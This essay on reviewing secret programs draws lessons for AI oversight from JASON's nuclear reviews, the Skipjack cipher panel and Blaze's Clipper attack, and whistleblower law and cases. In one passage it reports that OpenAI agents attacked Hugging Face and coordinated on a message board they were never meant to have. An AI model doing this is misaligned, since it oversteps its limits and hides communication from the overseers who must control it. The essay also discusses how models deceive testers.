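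The effect on pit production did not last. In 2018 the government adopted a plan to make 80 pits a year at two sites, according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026). NNSA justified the plan partly with a two-page assessment from 2019, in which JASON urged the country to restart production "expeditiously" but said it would need more information to assess the laboratories' research on aging in detail. Fretwell (2026) reports in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* that the factories may cost more than $30 billion.

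Congress then commissioned a full study. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), finished in March, found that the pits were aging slowly and that the changes seen so far did not cast doubt on their current performance. It still recommended building the capacity to make new pits as a precaution.

On July 15, NNSA provided a copy of JASON's summary that was titled "Unclassified" but had all the findings blacked out. The exemption it cited covers internal government advice, not classified information. NNSA released the full summary in August, after requests from campaign groups, but continued to withhold the report itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) argues that the findings undercut the agency's case for new pits, which the agency disputes. A sponsor can therefore delay the release of an inconvenient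 finding for months without claiming that it is classified.

### Limits and quarrels with sponsors

JASON's reputation has never fully recovered from the Vietnam War. Its scientists became known for a plan to detect enemy movements with a barrier of electronic sensors, although the physicist Freeman Dyson, a member, said that a separate group did that work. In 1967 Dyson and three colleagues wrote a secret report on the possible use of small nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. They concluded that the weapons would do little against scattered forces and that American troops would suffer terribly if the other side used them too. One of the four, Steven Weinberg, later admitted that they had more or less expected this conclusion and that he would not have helped otherwise, for ethical reasons. The analysis may well have been right, but reviewers with no stake in a program can still favor a particular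 conclusion.

The membership has also been narrow. Physicists have always dominated it, and the first woman joined in 1983. Letting members pick their successors keeps political appointees out but makes it easy for the group to keep choosing people like themselves. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) reviewed JASON's 1994 study of the Energy Department's program for maintaining weapons without tests. He argued that JASON was not truly independent of the department, because Drell and many others had close ties to it. He also found the study of little use, because the department had not asked JASON which projects were essential or whether they were worth the cost. This complaint is fair, but it applies to the department at least as much as to the scientists.

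JASON's sponsors have twice tried to end their sponsorship. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which then handled JASON's funding, wanted to choose three new members. JASON refused, the agency ended the relationship, and a more senior Pentagon office took over.

The second break nearly closed the group. At the end of March 2019, two days before JASON's contract expired, the Pentagon canceled the competition for the next one, an official told the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon said it still wanted independent advice but did not explain the decision. Steven Aftergood, a longtime critic of government secrecy, said in a story carried by the public radio station WUWF that JASON had offered "the opposite of cheerleading" and that the Pentagon may have tired of paying for it. Nobody has confirmed this. Cost is not a very convincing reason, since JASON needed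 only about $7 million a year, and the watchdog group POGO calculated that the Pentagon spent that much every six minutes.

NNSA, whose plans JASON had often examined, stepped in with a contract that ran until January 2020 (Physics World, *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure*, 2019). In December 2019, Congress directed the Pentagon to restore its arrangement with JASON under a different office (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The Pentagon then requested no money for it, and the House added $3 million.

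In 2021 the Pentagon signed a new contract with MITRE worth up to $47 million, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. Commitments under it have since reached $52.3 million. Washington Headquarters Services' *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) announced a higher limit in March 2026. The same month, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had tried to drop JASON in 2019, ordered another year of support for up to $7 million, according to HigherGov. The main contract was due to expire on August 27, 2026, and the Pentagon was looking for a research center to manage the group after that. JASON was working and funded in 2026, but its future depended on the department it often advises renewing the contract.

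### What a JASON for AI would need

In a January 2017 report for the Pentagon, JASON surveyed AI research and its possible military uses. The report observed that the "broad and unforeseen successes" of multi-layer neural networks, the kind that underlie today's frontier models, had "jolted" the field since 2010 (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2017). Checking whether a particular secret model is dangerous is a different job, and JASON's usual methods do not suit it well.

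The most obvious problem is speed. The pit review took two and a half years from the first briefing to the public summary, which was acceptable because plutonium changes over decades. A developer may replace an AI model before the next summer study begins. An AI group would need some already-cleared members who were available all year and could start within days. This would be hard for professors with teaching duties, and full-time staff would lose some of the independence that comes from having another job.

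Reviewers would also have to use the model themselves. In the pit study, JASON mainly judged measurements and calculations that the laboratories had made. That can work well when reviewers have decades of test records and can question two rival laboratories. But evaluators find many problems in AI systems only by experimenting with a running system. Reviewers who relied on the developer's briefings would learn mostly about dangers the developer had already considered.

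Staffing may be even harder. Seventy members would be about four times the midpoint of the earlier estimate of how many AI safety researchers could get into a secret American program. Physicists can do some of the work, such as judging statistical claims, but they can't replace people who know how models deceive testers. Many of those people work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to be hired by them. A strict rule against such ties might leave too few members, so the group would probably have to accept some former employees and bar them from reviewing their old employers. The Drell panel wanted a similar rule to keep weapon designers from reviewing their own weapons.

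Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for independent evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. This would speed up reviews and give evaluators better access. But evaluators who spend all their time at one company may come to share its assumptions, and they would still need someone outside the company to report to.

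Finally, an AI group should be able to start its own inquiries. Congress ordered both full pit studies, which shows that a sponsor's critics can get a question studied, but they have to know what to ask. In a secret AI program, the reviewers may be the only outsiders able to notice a question worth raising. Congress could give the group its own budget and a legal right to publish unclassified findings, so that an agency could not silence it by redacting a summary or letting a contract lapse. The agency could still refuse to show the group the model, as the Energy Department has refused records to the nuclear safety board.

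## Skipjack: a secret cipher reviewed by five outsiders, then by everyone

In the summer of 1993 the NSA, which now also has a role in testing AI models, showed five outside experts the complete design of Skipjack, a secret cipher. A cipher scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The experts concluded that Skipjack was strong. Five years later the government published the design, so cryptographers anywhere could look for mistakes the panel had missed. Few secret programs have allowed such a close comparison between review by a small cleared panel and open review.

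### The Clipper chip

Skipjack was part of a plan that President Clinton announced in April 1993. His administration wanted Americans to have strong encryption but did not want to lose the ability to wiretap them. It proposed a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, manufacturers could use Clipper as a drop-in replacement for chips based on the older Data Encryption Standard (DES).

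Two Clipper devices would agree on a new session key for each conversation. Before they could talk, they had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, a short block of data containing the session key, encrypted with a second key unique to the sending chip. Two "escrow agents" each held one part of that unique key. Police with legal authority could intercept the LEAF, read the chip's identity from it, collect both parts from the agents and recover the session key.

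Cryptographers generally distrust secret ciphers. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Every device that uses the cipher contains its design, so an enemy will probably get it eventually. Users can change a stolen key quickly, but replacing a cipher takes years. Publishing the design also lets strangers try to break it before anyone depends on it.

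The NSA nevertheless classified Skipjack as Secret and barred its release to foreigners. One reason was that the cipher used design techniques from the systems that protect classified information. The other was that anyone who knew the design could build a device that worked with Clipper chips but sent no usable LEAF, giving its owner the NSA's encryption without the wiretap access.

### What the panel did in five weeks

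To reassure the public, NIST invited 11 experts to examine Skipjack. They had to get a security clearance and report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Five accepted and six declined. That 45% acceptance rate is close to the middle of the 30% to 70% range assumed earlier for AI safety researchers, but the sample is tiny, and the six may have declined for reasons other than the clearance and secrecy requirements.

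The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of the research company BBN, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif, a computer company. Some were closer to the project than others. Sandia is a government laboratory, and Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes generous access. The panel met for three days in June, when Skipjack's designer explained every feature and the head of the NSA's evaluation team went through the team's results. In the following weeks, Denning ran tests at the NSA and Kent compared Skipjack with the agency's other ciphers. The panel met again for three days in July and published its report on July 28, 37 days after the first meeting.

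The panel first considered an attacker who tries every key. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits and DES's had 56, so Skipjack had 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for searching all of Skipjack's keys to cost as much as searching all DES keys cost in 1993. The panel concluded that there was no significant risk from this kind of search for 30 to 40 years. That conclusion assumed DES was a safe benchmark, and the only evidence for this was that nobody had demonstrated an ability to break it.

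Shortcut attacks, which exploit a weakness in the design, were harder to rule out. The panel acknowledged that it lacked time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, which would have taken many years of work. It concentrated on reviewing the NSA's process, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many of them for at least a year. The panel also ran modest tests of its own, using an NSA supercomputer to check that Skipjack's output looked random. NSA staff helped program and run these tests. The panel looked for patterns that would make some keys weak and tried two suspicious keys, all zeros and all ones. It also studied the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of slightly different messages and follows how the differences spread.

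The panel found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. It also said that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, because the panel had assumed throughout that the attacker knew the design. By the panel's account, the cipher satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, and the government kept it secret for other reasons.

The obvious complaint was that nobody could check the reviewers' findings. Readers had to trust five people, who had themselves relied heavily on the agency under review. An unsigned comment on the Interesting People mailing list asked whether any of the five was a cryptanalyst, someone who breaks ciphers, since "it takes a cryptanalyst to think dirty". This was partly unfair, because Brickell had broken a public-key cipher in the 1980s and the critic seems to have confused Maher with the co-author of a textbook. But better-known reviewers would not have made the findings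 checkable, because outsiders could not have repeated their work either.

### The fault that Matt Blaze found

The first serious fault came to light in 1994, in Clipper's wiretap arrangement rather than in the cipher. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found it as an unpaid volunteer testing a prototype of Tessera, a plug-in computer card with the same arrangement. He had no clearance and did not know how Skipjack worked. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes how a user could defeat the wiretap arrangement.

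*Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), a summary posted by an AT&T colleague with Blaze's permission, lists what the LEAF contained: a 32-bit number identifying the chip, the encrypted 80-bit session key and a 16-bit checksum (a short code for detecting invalid data). Another key, shared by all the chips, encrypted the whole block. Perry Metzger (1994) noted on the Cypherpunks mailing list that Blaze had worked out the checksum by experiment.

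A receiving chip would not communicate unless the LEAF looked valid. It could not decrypt the session key inside, because it did not have the sender's unique key, so it could check only the LEAF's 16-bit checksum. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random string of bits had one chance in 65,536 of passing. A computer that kept trying random strings had an even chance of finding one that worked within about 45,000 attempts. The user could then send this fake LEAF instead of the real one. The other chip would accept it, Skipjack would encrypt the conversation as usual, and police who intercepted the LEAF could not recover the session key.

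The attack defeated only the feature that the government had added for itself, and did not put users' messages at risk. Phil Karn (1994), an engineer at Qualcomm, pointed out that it gave no insight into breaking Skipjack. NIST replied that the system still met its basic design objective of secure communication that law enforcement could tap. AT&T argued that Clipper telephones differed from Tessera because their users could not get at the LEAF and a call is set up in real time. These practical objections are reasonable, but a criminal who wanted to avoid a wiretap could have used the Tessera card.

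Blaze's result also undercut one of the reasons for secrecy. The government had classified Skipjack partly to stop people from communicating with legitimate devices without a working LEAF, but Blaze had found a way for them to do that without learning the cipher.

The panel missed the fault mainly because of its remit. Clinton had promised experts access to the details of "the algorithm", so they assessed that. They knew this was not enough and wrote that security depended on the whole system, but parts of the key escrow system were still being designed, so they left the wider system to a later report. NSA staff had briefed them on the LEAF, but their description of it does not mention the checksum, and the briefing may not have covered it. Blaze had far less access than the panel, what AI evaluators would call black-box access, but he was free to test the part that turned out to be weak.

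### After the cipher became public

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998, and NIST put the design on its website. As far as anyone knows, the panel had not leaked it in the previous five years. The day after the release, a group in Israel that included Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir circulated its first observations. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) says the group made them "after several hours of analysis".

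Skipjack scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits, putting each block through 32 rounds. In *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) counted 128 table lookups and 320 XORs (basic operations that combine two strings of bits) in the whole process. By July 2 they could break a version with only three of the XORs removed. The attack took a few seconds on a personal computer.

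Biham, Biryukov and Shamir's best-known result on Skipjack is an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds, described in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). Standard differential cryptanalysis looks for differences that appear unusually often, whereas they looked for differences that could never appear.

Skipjack divides each block into four words. If two blocks differ only in the second word at the start of round 5, their fourth words will be identical after round 16, whatever the key. If two blocks differ only in the first word after round 28, their fourth words must have differed after round 16. So no pair of blocks can meet both conditions. An attacker who has encrypted many pairs can guess part of the key, use it to undo the outer rounds and see whether the impossible pattern appears. If it does, the guess is wrong. With enough pairs, the attacker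 can eliminate wrong keys until only the right one remains.

Nobody could use this attack in practice. Its less demanding version needed about 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker, more than two billion gigabytes of memory and about 2⁷⁸ steps, when there are only 2⁸⁰ keys to try. The attack also did not extend directly to the full 32 rounds.

The panel was therefore largely right about the cipher, but open review showed the public how thin the safety margin was. "No significant risk" could describe a cipher that fails only after losing half its rounds, or one that begins to fail after losing a single round. The NSA may have calculated the number of rounds very precisely or been lucky.

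Other people could also check the open reviewers' work. A second group, which included Lars Knudsen and David Wagner, announced attacks on up to 28 rounds soon after the declassification. In 2001 Louis Granboulan found that several of these attacks did not work as described. If the 1993 panel had made a similar mistake in its tests, nobody outside could have caught it.

This case has a serious weakness as an experiment, however. Skipjack was a good cipher, so a panel that simply repeated what the NSA told it would have reached the same verdict. Testing whether five people could catch a bad cipher in five weeks would require giving them one. The later reviewers also had newer techniques and as much time as they wanted.

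Open review doesn't catch everything either. HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, had been through two years of expert review before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in its mathematics. Birch reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and that the flaw roughly halved the scheme's effective key strength. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the flaw affected no system in use, so publishing it did little harm.

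### The withheld findings of December 2026

A few months later, on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, in separate tests by their researchers, unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

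Three days earlier, NSA (2026) had warned that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

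This is a rare public case of one government vouching for another's secret technical finding. Britain's confirmation is better than the NSA's word alone, but Whitehouse did not explain how his agency knew the finding was valid. British mathematicians may have reproduced the result or relied on American evidence. Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners.

Anthropic handled another set of results very differently. On November 16 it gave several outside cryptographers its work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards. The cryptographers belonged to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which lists 21 members, most of them academics. Two weeks later, CIRG explained in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack was important in theory but needed far more computation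 than older attacks when applied to the current standards. The next day, Ryan (2026) agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack did not break lattice cryptography, and anyone with the mathematics could check both conclusions.

Outsiders had to guess what the withheld findings were. On November 30, as rumors of a breakthrough circulated, Schneier (2026) warned in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can shock cryptographers without letting anyone read real traffic. He also thought the newer lattice systems were easier targets than older ones such as RSA. The withheld weaknesses turned out to be outside the post-quantum standards. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

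There is still a good case for waiting. Kerckhoffs's principle is about publishing designs and does not require anyone to publish a working attack before users can protect themselves. The warning also told users what to switch to. But an organization that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which systems to fix first.

### Why a model is harder to review than a cipher

A cryptographer can follow every step of Skipjack by hand, but nobody can read a frontier model's many billions of weights and predict everything the model will do. A cipher is broken when someone finds an attack faster than trying every key. No similarly exact definition exists for a dangerous model, because the danger depends partly on who uses it and what tools it has.

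Skipjack also stayed the same between the panel's 1993 verdict and the government's publication of the cipher in 1998, whereas a developer can retrain a model as soon as the reviewers leave. Even the December findings were easier to share than a model would be, because a mathematical attack can fit in a document that a second government can check without access to the AI that found it.

The second half of the Skipjack experiment, public review, would be hard to repeat with an AI model. Publishing a model's weights gives the model away, whereas a good cipher still protects messages after it is published. A developer could publish the design of its safeguards instead. But OpenAI has admitted that testers would have found some failures much harder to discover without inside information, which suggests that today's safeguards, unlike a good cipher, depend partly on secrecy.

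Blaze's discovery is more directly relevant to AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board they were never meant to have, and a panel allowed to examine only the model could have missed the board.

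## Thomas Drake and whistleblowing from secret programs

Matt Blaze could publish the fault he found in the Clipper system because he held no clearance. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, held a Top Secret clearance and had signed at least five agreements not to reveal the agency's secrets without its permission. When he decided that the NSA was wasting money on the wrong surveillance system, he complained to his superiors, Congress and the Pentagon's inspector general, and eventually talked to a newspaper reporter. The government charged him under the Espionage Act, but the case collapsed just before trial.

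### The complaint about Trailblazer

The NSA started the Trailblazer program in 2000 to collect and analyze intelligence from digital networks such as the internet. It planned to build the system largely from commercial technology and have it working by 2009. A small group inside the agency, including William Binney, Edward Loomis and Kirk Wiebe, preferred a cheaper prototype called ThinThread, which they said would also protect Americans' privacy better. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, turned it down. According to The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017), he did so because government lawyers doubted that ThinThread would work on a global scale and feared that it would sweep up too much data about Americans.

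Drake first went to senior NSA officials and then to members of Congress and their staff, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016). He also helped congressional investigators look into the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they told him not to let the NSA know, according to The Washington Spectator's *A Spy Describes the Intelligence Failures That Led to the 9/11 Attacks*. In September 2002 he joined a complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general, who audits the department and investigates misconduct in it. Binney, Loomis and Wiebe signed the complaint, as did Diane Roark, who had worked for the House intelligence committee. Drake, who still worked at the NSA, asked the inspector general's office to keep his name out of it.

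The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the inspector general was outside the agency but inside the same department. His auditors worked on the case from April 2003 to May 2004, with access to Top Secret documents and to NSA and contractor staff. Their report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (Department of Defense Inspector General, 2004), came out in December 2004, more than two years after the complaint. Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from management.

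The auditors largely agreed with the complaint about waste. POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes their main findings that the NSA was using resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available, and that its long-term plan might produce something "less capable" that would take longer and cost significantly more. A study for the House intelligence committee had already found in July 2001 that the NSA was running Trailblazer poorly and at too high a cost. The agency's own inspector general had also reported excessive labor rates and improper cost increases three months before the Pentagon audit appeared.

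The auditors could only make recommendations. By their count, the NSA rejected two of the six and partly accepted the other four. The NSA said the draft contained wrong or misleading information. It dropped Trailblazer in 2006, but it is unclear how much the audit influenced that decision.

It is also unclear what happened to the privacy complaint. The unredacted hotline allegations in the public copy concern waste, neglected alternatives and studies that the NSA had allegedly altered or suppressed. The blog emptywheel (2011) noted that Drake's lawyers mentioned no finding about privacy when they summarized the audit for the court. The auditors may have dealt with the complaint in the redacted pages, which make up most of the report. The public could read none of the report until June 2011, when POGO obtained a copy through a freedom of information request.

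### The reporter and the prosecution

According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Thomas Andrews Drake* (2010), a former congressional staff member asked Drake in November 2005 whether he would talk to a reporter. Washingtonian's *Indictment Continues Obama Administration’s War on Leaks* (2011) identifies the reporter as Siobhan Gorman of the *Baltimore Sun*, who wrote an award-winning series about waste and mismanagement at the NSA. Prosecutors alleged that Drake used an alias to exchange hundreds of encrypted emails with her and commented on her drafts. They also alleged that he pasted classified text into new documents without the original markings. Drake told The Washington Times (2011) that he had shared only unclassified data.

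FBI agents searched Drake's home in November 2007, and the NSA suspended his clearance. He resigned in April 2008 to avoid dismissal. In April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts: five of illegally keeping national defense information, four of lying to the FBI and one of obstruction. An earlier draft of the indictment had accused him of conspiring with the other complainants to reveal secrets, but prosecutors dropped that charge. Keeping documents is easier to prove than leaking them, and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the final indictment described the leaks at length without charging him with any.

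Drake had gone to the authorized channel and still faced up to 35 years in prison. According to POGO, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected with the help he gave the auditors. J. William Leonard, the former classification chief, was ready to testify for the defense. He later filed an unsuccessful complaint that one of the five documents should never have been classified.

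Secrecy then hurt the prosecution. The judge ruled that the government's steps to protect classified evidence were hampering the defense, according to the ABA Journal's *Ex-NSA Official Pleads to Misdemeanor as DOJ Drops More Serious Espionage Charges*. The government withdrew some of its evidence rather than reveal details of an NSA telecommunications program, according to The Nation's *Government Case Against Whistleblower Thomas Drake Collapses*. In June 2011 Drake pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. In the plea agreement (Department of Justice, 2011), he admitted taking "official NSA information" from the agency's network and giving it to someone not allowed to have it. The agreed facts do not describe the information as classified. He also gave up his right to request government records about the case.

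The judge sentenced Drake to a year of probation and 240 hours of community service. The prosecutor had wanted a $50,000 fine to "send a message" to other employees, according to Aftergood's *Handling of Drake Leak Case was “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011). The judge refused, saying Drake had been through "four years of hell". Other employees had probably already got the message from what had happened to Drake. He had spent $82,000 on lawyers and lost his job five years before he would have qualified for a pension. He was working by the hour in an Apple Store, as the judge noted in remarks that the Government Accountability Project's *Judge Has Choice Words for Justice Department’s Prosecution of Drake* reproduces.

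John Crane, a former senior official in the Pentagon inspector general's office, said that his colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department and had withheld or perhaps destroyed evidence. The claim that the office exposed Drake remains an allegation, but it is especially serious for anyone who relies on an inspector general. A later Justice Department investigation found no evidence that Crane's colleagues had improperly destroyed audit documents, according to Government Executive (2018). The Pentagon inspector general's office accepted that Drake was a whistleblower but found no evidence that NSA officials had pursued him for that reason, according to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon likely destroyed evidence NSA whistle-blower case*.

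### What the law allows now

Drake would have better legal protection today, at least on paper. President Obama issued a directive against reprisals in the intelligence agencies in 2012. Congress put similar rules into law in 2014 and extended protection to the agencies' contractors in 2018. These rules cover reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A dangerous AI system could fit the last category, but the rules protect the employee only if the report goes to an approved recipient.

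| Recipient | May an intelligence employee disclose classified information to them? | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Yes, if they have the clearance and the need to know | Yes |
| The agency's inspector general | Yes | Yes |
| The House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes, by the procedure described below | Yes |
| An outside AI evaluator | Only if the government has cleared and admitted the evaluator | No |
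| Journalists and the public | No | No, and the employee may go to prison |

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets the usual route to Congress for an "urgent concern". The employee gives the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions for contacting the committees securely. An urgent concern can be a serious problem in running a secret program, but it can't be a difference of opinion about public policy. Officials might treat a safety researcher's complaint that a model is too dangerous to deploy as a difference of opinion about policy.

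This route can fail even when the inspector general does the job properly. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence held it back because Justice Department lawyers said it did not qualify. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and the administration released it after a public fight. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 others, including the Pentagon's.

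Whistleblowers from the most tightly held programs face a further obstacle. Russ Tice, another NSA employee, wanted to tell the intelligence committees about special access programs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Would-Be NSA Whistleblower Can’t Get Congress’ Attention*, the NSA told him that he had every right to petition Congress but that the committees were not cleared for his information. It told him to go to an inspector general first.

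Agencies are barred from revoking a security clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. An employee who thinks this has happened can appeal inside the agency and then ask a panel of three inspectors general to review the case. The panel can recommend a remedy, but the agency's head makes the final decision. The employee may be unable to do the job during this process.

A different law covers contractors that do classified work for the Pentagon outside the intelligence agencies. Their employees can report dangers to an inspector general or a member of Congress and can eventually sue over retaliation, but the law gives them no new right to disclose classified information. An AI researcher's protection could therefore depend on which agency signed the contract.

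None of these laws allows publication. Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies may sometimes take unclassified information to the press, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 in the case of an air marshal, Robert MacLean. People who leak classified information can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and judges in those cases have generally refused to let defendants argue that the public benefited. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who sent a news site a single report about Russian hacking, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison. The government can also take the profits from a book or article if the author skipped the required review.

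### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Employees of private AI companies have more freedom to speak, although the law protecting them is new and incomplete. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or managers who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

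A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover employees and contractors much more broadly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, after complaints that AI companies were using employment agreements to keep staff quiet. It would protect people who report legal violations, security flaws that could let someone steal the technology, or substantial dangers that the company had failed to address, whether they report to federal officials, to Congress or inside the company. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

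The limits of both became relevant in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports, on October 1, said the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), they published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

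OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

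Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the three sent. A company can support outside review and still have good reason to fire someone who ignores its rules on confidential material. But if the rules were vague, or if managers applied them only when the contact became inconvenient, other employees will probably tell evaluators less. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect a report to METR, because METR is not a government body or a manager at OpenAI.

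If the same work had been classified, Korbak could not have discussed it with METR unless the government had cleared METR's staff and admitted them to the program. Balesni could not have relied on his own judgment about which details to remove, because only an authorized official could have cleared the edited text for release. Either man could have faced prosecution as well as dismissal for a mistake. All three would have needed official approval to publish a letter describing the work, and the newspapers might never have learned that they had left.

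Staff on a secret federal AI project could still take everything they knew to an inspector general. That would be much safer than calling a reporter, but the Trailblazer audit took 20 months, far too slow for a frontier model. The office would also need people who knew how to test AI. California could do little to help, because its attorney general has no right to see federal secrets and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities.

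### Why governments restrict disclosure

A cleared employee usually sees only part of a program and may not know why a harmless-looking fact is secret. Drake may have been right that everything he gave the reporter was unclassified, but a government cannot let each employee decide alone what is classified. A mistaken leak is also impossible to undo. A report explaining how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help others do the same, at least until the developer fixed the flaw.

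Whistleblowers can also be wrong about the underlying dispute. The auditors supported the complaint about Trailblazer's cost, but the public part of their report does not show that ThinThread would have worked on the scale Hayden wanted. An inspector general can question people on both sides, whereas readers of a leaked document may see only the evidence the leaker chose.

Internal complaints sometimes succeed. The NSA's inspector general concluded that one analyst's surveillance project had gone too far (Insurance Journal, *NSA Watchdog Concluded One Analyst’s Surveillance Project Went Too Far*, 2022). Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized the agency's oversight but said the episode showed "loud and vocal dissent" inside it. Robert Peurifoy pressed for safer nuclear weapons from within the system for about 16 years, though a newspaper story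 helped at the end.

Employees also learn from the cases that go badly. Edward Snowden had seen what happened to Drake, and in 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of NSA files instead of going to an inspector general. The leak was far larger than anything the government had accused Drake of. Snowden later told a reporter, in remarks carried by The Nation, that taking evidence of serious wrongdoing to an inspector general "is often a mistake".

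## Frontier models on classified US networks

By late 2026 the US military had agreements to run frontier models from several leading American developers on networks that hold secret and top secret information. An engineer who found a fault in one of those deployments would have to report it under the rules that now cover people like Thomas Drake. The public knows a surprising amount about how these arrangements work, mainly because the Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic and had to defend itself in court.

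### Which models run where

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. That July it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to build military prototypes, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

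The department extended these deals to classified networks in 2026. xAI reached an agreement in February, and OpenAI followed on February 27. On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the department's category for cloud systems holding Secret information, and Level 7, for more sensitive systems. Some of the companies mainly sell chips or computing power, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public, so the list does not show which models people can use, or on which network.

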